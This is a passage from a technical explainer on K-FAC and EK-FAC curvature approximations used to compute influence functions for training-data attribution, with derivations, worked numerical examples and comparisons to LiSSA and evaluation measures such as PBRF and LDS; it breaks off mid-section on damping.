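# K-FAC and EK-FAC curvature approximations in training-data attribution

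## What influence functions compute and why curvature is the obstacle

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. A developer might want to know which documents led a language model to give a certain answer, or which mislabelled images caused a classifier's mistakes. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example takes far too much compute. Influence functions instead use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

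The calculation requires inverting a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the model's parameters, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates that matrix with much less computation. James Martens and Roger Grosse published it in 2015 as a way to speed up training, and Thomas George and colleagues refined it in 2018 into eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC). Researchers later applied both methods to attribution. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million.

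### From reweighting one example to a formula

Let the vector $\theta$ hold a model's $D$ parameters, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, $\bar L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\bar L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z_m,\theta).$$

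Setting $\varepsilon=1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and $\varepsilon=-1/N$ deletes it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$:

$$\nabla\bar L(\theta^*(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)=0$, where the Hessian $H=\nabla^2\bar L(\theta^*)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}$ gives $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$, the change in the parameters per unit of extra weight.

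Parameter changes are hard to interpret, so in practice one picks a query, meaning the input (or prompt and completion) whose output is to be explained, and a number $f(\theta)$ measured on it, such as the log-probability of the completion. The chain rule then gives the influence of $z_m$ on the query:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

When $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score means that more weight on $z_m$ would make the completion more likely.

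A one-parameter example shows that the formula works. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, so that training returns the mean of the data. Here $H=1$, and the formula predicts that adding a second copy of $x_m$ moves the mean by $(x_m-\theta^*)/N$. The true shift is $(x_m-\theta^*)/(N+1)$. The small difference arises because the formula is a first-order estimate.

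The training gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and hardly any influence. The query gradient shows which parameter changes matter for the output in question. The inverse Hessian, which links the two gradients, accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If a push goes in a direction where the loss on the other points rises steeply, they cancel most of it, while in a flat direction the parameters move freely. Koh and Liang illustrate the need for this term with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, the product of the gradients alone scores every training 7 as helpful to a test 7 and every 1 as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful training images are 7s, and they are identified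 only when the inverse Hessian is included.

### A matrix with 10^18 entries

$H$ has one row and one column per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has $10^9\times10^9=10^{18}$ entries, which take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of $D^3=10^{27}$ operations. The convolutional network on which Koh and Liang checked their method had 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian had under seven million entries. The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$.

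However, the formula uses the inverse only when multiplied by a gradient. This inverse-curvature product, which papers call an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), is a vector the same length as $\theta$. One can compute it once for the query gradient and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example, so a search through a million examples needs only one inverse-curvature product per query. The remaining problem is to compute that product without ever forming the full matrix.

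### Eigenvalues, and where the Hessian breaks down

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ as it was, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. For a curvature matrix the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction: large where the loss valley is steep-sided, near zero where it is flat. Multiplying a vector by the inverse means splitting the vector into components along the eigenvectors and dividing each component by its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.001 therefore multiplies its component by 1,000. That is the resistance idea again, but it also means that the flattest directions, where curvature is hardest to estimate, can dominate the answer.

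$H$ has no inverse if any of its eigenvalues is zero, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of the component along its eigenvector. The derivation excludes both cases by assuming a unique minimum. Neural networks violate this assumption because they usually have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well, and because engineers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang had this problem with their own network, which had not converged after 500,000 iterations. They used damping, adding a constant $\lambda=0.01$ to every eigenvalue, which is the same as inverting $H+\lambda I$ instead of $H$.

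Damping alone does not reliably fix an indefinite Hessian. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) points out that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are not necessarily small, so $H+\lambda I$ can still have negative eigenvalues. Damping can also move a negative eigenvalue close to zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of $-0.0099$ becomes $0.0001$, and inversion multiplies that component by 10,000.

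### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

The usual solution is to change the matrix. Write the network's outputs on example $i$ as $h_i(\theta)$; for a classifier these are the logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters, and $C_i$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Hessian then splits exactly into two parts:

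$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial h_{i,k}}\,\nabla^2_\theta h_{i,k}}_{R}.$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which captures the curvature from the loss function, while $R$ captures the curvature of the network itself. Linearizing the network around the current parameters removes $R$ and leaves $G$. Standard losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so $u^\top Gu$ is an average of non-negative terms for every direction $u$, and $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Many of its eigenvalues can still be zero, because its rank cannot exceed the number of examples times the number of outputs. The standard choice is therefore $G+\lambda I$, whose eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$.

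The damping term $\lambda$ also controls how much the curvature affects the influence score. A gradient component along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ is divided by $\mu+\lambda$. Damping therefore has almost no effect when $\mu$ is far above $\lambda$, but when $\mu$ is far below $\lambda$, the divisor is roughly $\lambda$ regardless of the true curvature. If $\lambda$ is far above every eigenvalue, all components are divided by roughly the same number, and the influence score is approximately a rescaled dot product of two gradients.

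The error from dropping $R$ shrinks as the model comes to predict its training data almost perfectly, because the weights in $R$ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, add that $R$ is also negligible in very wide networks that stay close to their linear approximation throughout training. For networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states that $G$ and $H$ coincide wherever $H$ exists. Hong and colleagues correctly show that this equality holds only within a layer. Their counterexample has two weights, $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, and its second derivative in either weight alone is zero, but the mixed derivative is not. Outside these cases, $R$ can contain real information about curvature, positive as well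 as negative. Researchers in optimisation drop it because $G$ behaves better numerically, but as Hong and colleagues note, that does not prove it irrelevant to attribution.

### The Fisher matrix and pseudo-gradients

$G$ still contains Jacobians, which are awkward to work with for a model that has tens of thousands of outputs per token. A second description of the same matrix uses only ordinary gradients. The Fisher information matrix is

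$$F=\mathbb E_{x}\;\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)^\top\big],$$

where $x$ runs over the training inputs and the label $\hat y$ comes from the model's own output distribution. For this to make sense the loss has to be a negative log-likelihood. That covers the usual cases, as Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, explain: minimising squared error or cross-entropy is the same as fitting a probability model by maximum likelihood.

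Martens gives a general condition under which $F=G$, namely that the output distribution belongs to an exponential family with the network's outputs as its natural parameters. Squared error meets this condition, as does softmax with cross-entropy if the softmax is counted as part of the loss rather than the network. Under this condition, the second derivative $C_i$ does not depend on the label. For a softmax with probabilities $p$, it equals $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_{\hat y}-p$, where $e_{\hat y}$ has a one at the sampled label and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over labels drawn from $p$ gives the same matrix.

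The labels must be sampled from the model's predictions. Using the training labels, whose gradients are already available, gives the empirical Fisher instead. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher need not resemble the curvature at all. When a model fits its data, the gradients on the true labels go to zero and so does the empirical Fisher, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Its curvature in the logit is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, but the squared gradient on the true label is $0.01^2=0.0001$, which is too small by a factor of 99. Sampling from the model gives the right value on average because it draws the wrong label one time in a hundred, and the gradient on that label is large.

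Grosse and colleagues call the gradients on sampled labels pseudo-gradients, to distinguish them from the training gradients in the influence formula. Pseudo-gradients require little extra computation, since one sampled label per input gives an unbiased estimate of $F$. However, Kunstner and colleagues found the empirical Fisher in third-party versions of K-FAC, and they list the original EK-FAC paper among the works that used it in place of $F$. Anyone comparing implementations therefore has to check whether the code uses sampled or training labels.

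### LiSSA: solving afresh for every query

Before K-FAC entered the field, the common way to obtain an inverse-curvature product was LiSSA, the Linear-time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, devised it for convex optimisation, and Koh and Liang adopted it for influence functions. It relies on the matrix version of the series $1/x=1+(1-x)+(1-x)^2+\dots$. Starting from $r_0=v$, it repeats

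$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size; after enough steps $\alpha r_j$ comes close to $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. Automatic differentiation delivers the product of $\tilde G$ with a vector without forming the matrix, so memory grows only in proportion to $D$, but each step costs at least as much as a gradient computation. Klochkov and Liu show that the recursion amounts to stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic, and that the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to $\lambda$. They estimate that eigenvalue at about 270 for the image classifier ResNet-18 and about 5,600 for the language model Mistral 7B, which at $\lambda=5$ means at least 150 and 2,000 steps respectively. Smaller damping needs proportionally more, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence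 Functions* (2025), a review, speaks of thousands of iterations for accurate results. The vector $v$ enters the recursion at the first step and stays in it, so nothing carries over from one query to the next: a hundred queries take a hundred runs.

### Kronecker products: a large matrix from two small ones

The alternative is to do the work on the matrix once, in a form that makes its inverse cheap to apply to any vector. K-FAC gets this form from the Kronecker product, by writing each layer's block of $G$ as the product of two small matrices. The Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ replaces every entry $a_{ij}$ of $A$ with the whole matrix $S$ multiplied by $a_{ij}$. With the matrix $A$ from above and a diagonal $S$:

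$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&8&0&4\\1&0&2&0\\0&4&0&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse of the product is the product of the inverses:

$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}.$$

We can invert the four-by-four matrix $A\otimes S$ by inverting only the two-by-two matrices $A$ and $S$, which gives $\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 3 and 1, and those of $S$ are 1 and 4, so the eigenvalues of $A\otimes S$ are the pairwise products 3, 12, 1 and 4. Its eigenvectors are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$.

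On a real layer the saving is enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries; two factors of size 1,000 by 1,000 have two million between them. Even the multiplication avoids the large matrix. If $V$ is the gradient for the layer, arranged in the shape of its weight matrix, and $\mathrm{vec}(V)$ is the same numbers stacked column by column, then for symmetric factors

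$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V)=\mathrm{vec}\big(S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}\big),$$

which is two ordinary matrix multiplications.

### Two yardsticks

A block of $G$ is seldom an exact Kronecker product, so the result needs checking. The obvious reference is retraining without the example, but this is awkward for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. First, retraining starts from a random initialisation, while the formula describes a small move from the finished model. Second, damping holds the parameters near their old values. Third, the original training had not converged, so retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer. These three account for most of the gap, and Bae and colleagues regard them more as a difference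 in the question being answered than as errors. The other two sources, treating the response as linear in $\varepsilon$ and solving the linear system inexactly, are actual errors.

They therefore defined the quantity that damped Gauss-Newton influence does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the final parameters, converged or not, and in the notation of Grosse and colleagues, it is

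$$\theta^s(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(h_i(\theta),h_i(\theta^s)\big)+\varepsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training set. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds its tangent line at the old ones. For squared error it reduces to $\tfrac12(h-h^s)^2$, which does not depend on the true label. The second term is the loss on the reweighted example, and the third is damping, written here as a penalty on distance from $\theta^s$.

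By construction, $\theta^s$ is the minimum at $\varepsilon=0$, even if training stopped halfway. The divergence also has zero gradient there, so the residual $R$ drops out, and repeating the earlier derivation gives exactly $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to the classical influence.

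One can compute the PBRF by fine-tuning from $\theta^s$ on this objective. In handwritten-digit classifiers, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF and −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. The measure has since become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for the effect of reweighting whole groups of examples.

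Comparing an influence estimate with the PBRF, or with an inverse-curvature product from a slow but accurate solver, tests the solver that produced the estimate. The PBRF comparison also includes the error from linearising, which was small in most of the networks that Bae and colleagues examined. Neither comparison shows whether the PBRF is what a user wants to know, a question that Grosse and colleagues expressly set aside.

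The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole method. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed it on the principle that good attribution scores should predict what happens when the training set changes. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model from scratch on each. For a given query, record the output of every one of these models. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists,

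$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta^*(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\;\Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\mathcal I_f(z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its ordering has no relation to the true one. Because only ranks count, scores that are all too large by the same factor lose nothing.

Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models suffice for a stable estimate, so the LDS is practical only for models that can be retrained hundreds of times. The LDS also combines every source of error, so a solver could compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ accurately to many decimal places and still get a mediocre score. Adding up attribution scores assumes that examples act independently. This assumption fails for near-duplicates, because deleting both may change a lot even though deleting either one changes little.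 Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS.

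## How K-FAC factors the curvature of one layer

K-FAC comes from research on faster training, which needs inverse-curvature products just as influence functions do. Ordinary gradient descent takes the best step of a given length in parameter space, while natural gradient descent takes the best step that changes the model's predicted probabilities by a given amount. For small steps, the natural-gradient step is a multiple of $-F^{-1}\nabla\bar L$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. Since $F$ equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ for the usual losses, an efficient method for computing natural-gradient steps can also compute influence scores efficiently.

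*On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons* (Heskes, 2000) replaces the Fisher matrix of a network of fully connected layers with a "layered approximation", and uses it to speed up learning and to choose which weights to prune. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) arrives at a similar approximation and builds a practical optimizer around it. Heskes computes the gradient statistics exactly, which takes a lot of computation when a network has many outputs, and sets a fixed damping constant by hand. Martens and Grosse estimate the statistics from sampled labels and adjust the damping during training.

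The main alternative to K-FAC was Hessian-free optimization, which finds each step with an iterative solver. The solver can take hundreds of iterations, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, so it has the same drawback in training that LiSSA has in attribution. Methods that keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix need little computation per update, but they ignore every interaction between weights. Martens and Grosse estimate that these methods need 10,000 to 100,000 updates on problems where Hessian-free optimization needs about 100. They wanted a matrix that keeps the interactions and whose inverse they could compute directly.

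### From one gradient to two small matrices

A fully connected layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs multiplies its input activations $a$ by a $P \times M$ weight matrix $W$. The resulting pre-activations, $s=Wa$, then go through a nonlinearity such as ReLU. (A bias can be included as an extra column of $W$ whose input is fixed at 1.) Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to $s$, of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's output distribution. The weight $W_{kj}$ affects the output only through the term $W_{kj}a_j$ in $s_k$, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $W_{kj}$ is $g_ka_j$. The pseudo-gradient of the whole layer is therefore the outer product $ga^\top$, whose $MP$ entries are determined by the $M+P$ entries of $a$ and $g$.

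Stacking the columns of this matrix gives the vector $a\otimes g$. The layer's block of $G$ is the average outer product of that vector with itself, over training inputs and sampled labels:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^\top\big]=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big].$$

Up to this point the derivation is exact. Each case contributes a Kronecker product, but an average of many Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product itself, and the rule for inverting factor by factor no longer applies. K-FAC restores the rule by averaging the two parts separately:

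$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes S.$$

$A$ is the $M\times M$ matrix of second moments of the activations, and $S$ is the $P\times P$ matrix of second moments of the pseudo-gradients. A forward pass gives the activations of every layer, and one extra backward pass with sampled labels gives the pseudo-gradients. K-FAC replaces the layer's curvature matrix with the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and do not expect it to become exact under any realistic assumptions.

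### An example with four weights

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that only two cases ever occur, equally often:

- $a=(2,0)$ with $g=(1,0)$
- $a=(0,1)$ with $g=(0,2)$

In the first case $a\otimes g=(2,0,0,0)$, and in the second it is $(0,0,0,2)$. Averaging the two outer products gives the true block, $\mathrm{diag}(2,0,0,2)$. K-FAC averages $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ separately, which gives $A=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and $S=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,2)$. Their Kronecker product is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,4,\,0.25,\,1)$.

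The table lists the four weights in the order they appear on the diagonal. The last two columns show what the inverse does to a gradient component of 1 with damping $\lambda=0.1$.

| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC curvature | True response | K-FAC response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.86 |
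| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The largest error is in the second row. Input 1 is active only in the first case, where output 2 has no pseudo-gradient, so the weight that connects them has no curvature. K-FAC still gives this weight a nonzero curvature because it multiplies the average for input 1 by the average for output 2, and both are large. K-FAC also overestimates the total curvature, as 6.25 instead of 4, because large activations occur with small pseudo-gradients in this example.

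How much this matters for attribution depends on which examples one scores. Training examples that resemble the two cases have gradients only on the first and last weights. K-FAC makes all their scores about 1.9 times too large, so their ranking doesn't change. But suppose someone fits $A$ and $S$ on a sample of the data and then scores a document unlike anything in that sample, whose gradient falls on the second weight. K-FAC makes that weight's contribution to the score 41 times too small.

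### What separate averaging discards

The replacement is exact if the products $a_ia_j$ are uncorrelated with the products $g_kg_l$. Descriptions of K-FAC usually assume that activations and pseudo-gradients are independent, because independence would guarantee this. Sampling the labels guarantees only that $a$ and $g$ are uncorrelated, since the pseudo-gradient for any fixed input averages to zero over the labels. The products $a_ia_j$ and $g_kg_l$ can still be correlated. In the example, giving each $g$ a random sign would remove any correlation between $a$ and $g$ but leave every matrix unchanged.

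An interpretation that Martens and Grosse credit to Heskes makes the loss more concrete. Change the weights by a small amount $\Delta W$. The pre-activations on a given input then change by $\Delta W\,a$, and the effect on the predictions depends on how sensitive they are to the pre-activations on that input. Write $S_x=\mathbb E[gg^\top\mid x]$ for this sensitivity. The exact curvature along $\Delta W$ is

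$$\mathbb E_x\big[(\Delta W a)^\top S_x\,(\Delta W a)\big],$$

and K-FAC puts the average $S$ in place of $S_x$. It keeps the correlations among the activations and those among the pseudo-gradients, but treats the model as equally sensitive on every input.

A classifier's curvature depends on how confident the model is. In a two-class model, the curvature in the logit is about 25 times as high on an input that leaves the model undecided as on one where it gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99. This variation can cause errors in K-FAC's averaging when confident and uncertain inputs activate units to different degrees. K-FAC then overestimates the curvature of the weights leading out of units that respond mainly to easy inputs, and underestimates it for units that respond mainly to hard ones.

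Martens and Grosse also derive a formula for the error. For a pair of weights with activations $a_1,a_2$ and pseudo-gradients $g_1,g_2$, it equals

$$\kappa(a_1,a_2,g_1,g_2)+\mathbb E[a_1]\,\kappa(a_2,g_1,g_2)+\mathbb E[a_2]\,\kappa(a_1,g_1,g_2),$$

where $\kappa$ stands for a cumulant, a generalisation of the covariance that measures interaction among three or four variables beyond what their pairwise relations explain. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, so K-FAC is accurate to the extent that activations and pseudo-gradients look jointly Gaussian. Martens and Grosse know of no argument why they should.

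Martens and Grosse tested the approximation on a network small enough to compute the exact Fisher matrix. It classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and had four hidden layers of 20 tanh units. They stopped training after seven steps, at an error rate of 5 per cent, and compared the exact Fisher with the Kronecker-factored one over the middle four layers. The absolute errors added up to 2,894.4. Adding the absolute values of the three cumulant terms, so that they cannot cancel, gave an upper bound of 4,134.6. The higher-order cumulants therefore account for roughly the right amount of error. Neither sum measures the error relative to the size of the Fisher. For that, Martens and Grosse rely on images of the two matrices, and conclude from them that K-FAC captures the "coarse structure".

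### Cutting the ties between layers

The same derivation works for weights in two different layers, $i$ and $j$. Their block of $G$ is $\mathbb E[a_ia_j^\top\otimes g_ig_j^\top]$, and one can again average the activation product and the pseudo-gradient product separately. This gives a full matrix of Kronecker-factored blocks, which Martens and Grosse knew no efficient general way to invert. The usual form of K-FAC therefore also assumes that pseudo-gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, and sets every block that links two layers to zero.

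A network with one weight in each of two layers shows what this discards. Let the output be $w_2w_1x$, with squared error, both weights at 1 and inputs of $\pm1$. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the product $w_2w_1$ almost unchanged, so that direction has no curvature, while raising both has a curvature of 2. The block-diagonal approximation keeps only the two ones on the diagonal and assigns a curvature of 1 to both directions. It misses any way in which one layer can compensate for a change in another.

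Blocks between layers are often large in practice, and Martens and Grosse do not claim otherwise. Their argument concerns the inverse. The Fisher is the covariance matrix of the pseudo-gradients, and each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scale, the coefficients of the best linear prediction of one variable from all the others. Two variables can be strongly correlated and still have a zero between them in the inverse, if the remaining variables already supply everything that one could tell about the other. Consider three variables in a chain:

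$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.33&-0.67&0\\-0.67&1.67&-0.67\\0&-0.67&1.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first and third variables have a correlation of 0.25, but the first doesn't help predict the third once the second is known, so their entry in the inverse matrix is zero. Martens and Grosse expect the same pattern in a network. The other derivatives in a weight's layer should help most in predicting that weight's derivative, followed by those in the adjacent layers, because backpropagation passes information only between neighbouring layers.

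Training and attribution both use the inverse of the curvature matrix, so the inverse must be accurate. If $F_0$ replaces $F$, the error in the product of the inverse with a gradient $v$ is at most $\|v\|\,\|F^{-1}-F_0^{-1}\|$, however badly $F_0$ matches $F$. In the MNIST network, the block-diagonal matrix was a rather poor approximation to the full Kronecker-factored matrix, but its inverse approximated the full matrix's inverse reasonably well.

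In the chain, K-FAC still underestimates the diagonal of the inverse. It inverts each diagonal block separately, which gives 1, 1 and 1, but the true values are 1.33, 1.67 and 1.33. Inverting a block separately can only underestimate the corresponding block of the inverse, because it ignores how the other layers' weights would adjust to compensate for a change in that block's layer.

Martens and Grosse's second variant reduces this error by using a block-tridiagonal inverse, with nonzero blocks only within each layer and between adjacent layers. It models the pseudo-gradients of each layer as a linear function of those in the layer above, plus noise. The linear map is a Kronecker product, so applying it takes little compute. The noise covariance is a difference of two Kronecker products and needs a more elaborate decomposition, and the method also has to store factors that link adjacent layers.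 In the MNIST network, this variant approximated the inverse significantly better than the block-diagonal one, even within the diagonal blocks. Researchers working on attribution nevertheless adopted the simpler block-diagonal version.

The evidence for block structure in the inverse is limited, since it comes from pictures of one small network early in training. Martens and Grosse also added damping before computing the inverse, which by itself makes the inverse more block-diagonal, because $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows. For the network with two weights, the off-diagonal entries of the damped inverse are 99 per cent as large as the diagonal ones at $\lambda=0.01$, and 10 per cent as large at $\lambda=9$.

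### Where the approximation is exact

In *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks and application to the nonlinear case*, Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin (2018) studied networks without nonlinearities, trained with squared error. Such a network can only perform linear regression, but its curvature has an exact formula. They proved that every block of the Fisher matrix, including those between layers, is exactly the Kronecker product that K-FAC uses. With squared error, sampling a label amounts to adding Gaussian noise of fixed covariance to the output, so the pseudo-gradient at the output has the same distribution for every input. Linear layers pass it backwards through fixed matrices, so the sensitivity $S_x$ is also the same for every input, and replacing it with its average introduces no error.

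The second assumption does not hold in these networks. The blocks between layers are not zero, the inverse is not block-diagonal, and Bernacchia and colleagues found that the off-diagonal blocks contribute as much to the natural gradient as the diagonal ones. Setting them to zero still gives the right direction, because every block in a row of the inverse contributes the same term. K-FAC computes one of these terms, and the result differs from an exact natural gradient only by a constant factor, the number of layers. ("An" exact natural gradient, because the Fisher of a deep linear network is singular and has many generalised inverses. All of them change the network's output in the same way.)

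In the network with two weights, suppose the training gradient and the query gradient are both $(1,1)$. Multiplying the training gradient by the pseudo-inverse of $G$ gives $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and the dot product with the query gradient gives an influence score of 1. The block-diagonal inverse gives $(1,1)$ and a score of 2, which is too large by a factor of two, the number of layers. If every score is off by the same factor, the rankings don't change. With damping of $\lambda=1$, the two scores are 0.67 and 1, so the factor falls to 1.5. In a larger network, the factor can vary from one direction to another, depending on how the curvature compares with $\lambda$, and then the rankings may change as well.

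*Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (Bae, Zhang and Grosse, 2018) cites the exactness result to justify assuming that activations and pseudo-gradients are independent. The result is weak support for that assumption in ordinary networks, because $S_x$ varies with the input in nearly every network of interest. A ReLU unit passes gradients on some inputs and blocks them on others, and the curvature of a softmax output depends on the predicted probabilities.

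Dangel and colleagues point out that separate averaging is exact whenever either $aa^\top$ or the average $gg^\top$ is the same for every example. This holds for deep linear regression and for any network on a dataset with a single example. They use both cases to test software, because correct code must then reproduce the layer blocks of $G$. When they sample labels, they draw 25,000 per input to bring the estimate close enough. The linear test also distinguishes the true Fisher from the empirical one. The empirical Fisher uses the training labels, so the output gradient is the model's error on each example. That error depends on the input, so K-FAC no longer reproduces the matrix it approximates.

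### Applying the inverse

With the blocks separated and factored, each layer's part of the inverse-curvature product is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$, where $V$ is the layer's gradient arranged in the shape of $W$. Inverting the factors takes on the order of $M^3+P^3$ operations and the two multiplications take $M^2P+MP^2$, while inverting the exact block would take $(MP)^3$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC takes about two billion operations to invert the factors and another two billion for each product, compared with $10^{18}$ to invert the exact block.

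The gradient of a single example in such a layer is an outer product, which makes the calculation cheaper still and also makes the score easier to interpret. Write $\delta_m$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pre-activations, and $\delta_q$ for that of the query quantity. Leaving damping aside, the layer contributes

$$-\big(a_q^\top A^{-1}a_m\big)\big(\delta_q^\top S^{-1}\delta_m\big)$$

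to the influence score. The first bracket measures how similar the two examples' activations are, and the second how similar their gradients are. A training example needs both to have much influence through the layer. The inverses reduce the weight of patterns that most inputs share, so two examples that both activate a rarely used combination of units count as more similar than two that activate the usual ones.

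Martens and Grosse proved that an undamped K-FAC step is the same as an ordinary gradient step in a transformed network, whose activations and pseudo-gradients have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations within a layer. A K-FAC influence score is likewise a plain dot product of gradients in that transformed network. Rescaling or shifting the input features, with the weights adjusted to compensate, therefore leaves undamped K-FAC scores unchanged, but it can arbitrarily change the plain dot product of the original gradients.

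Damping complicates the inverse, because $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ is a sum of two Kronecker products. Martens and Grosse avoid the problem by damping each factor separately:

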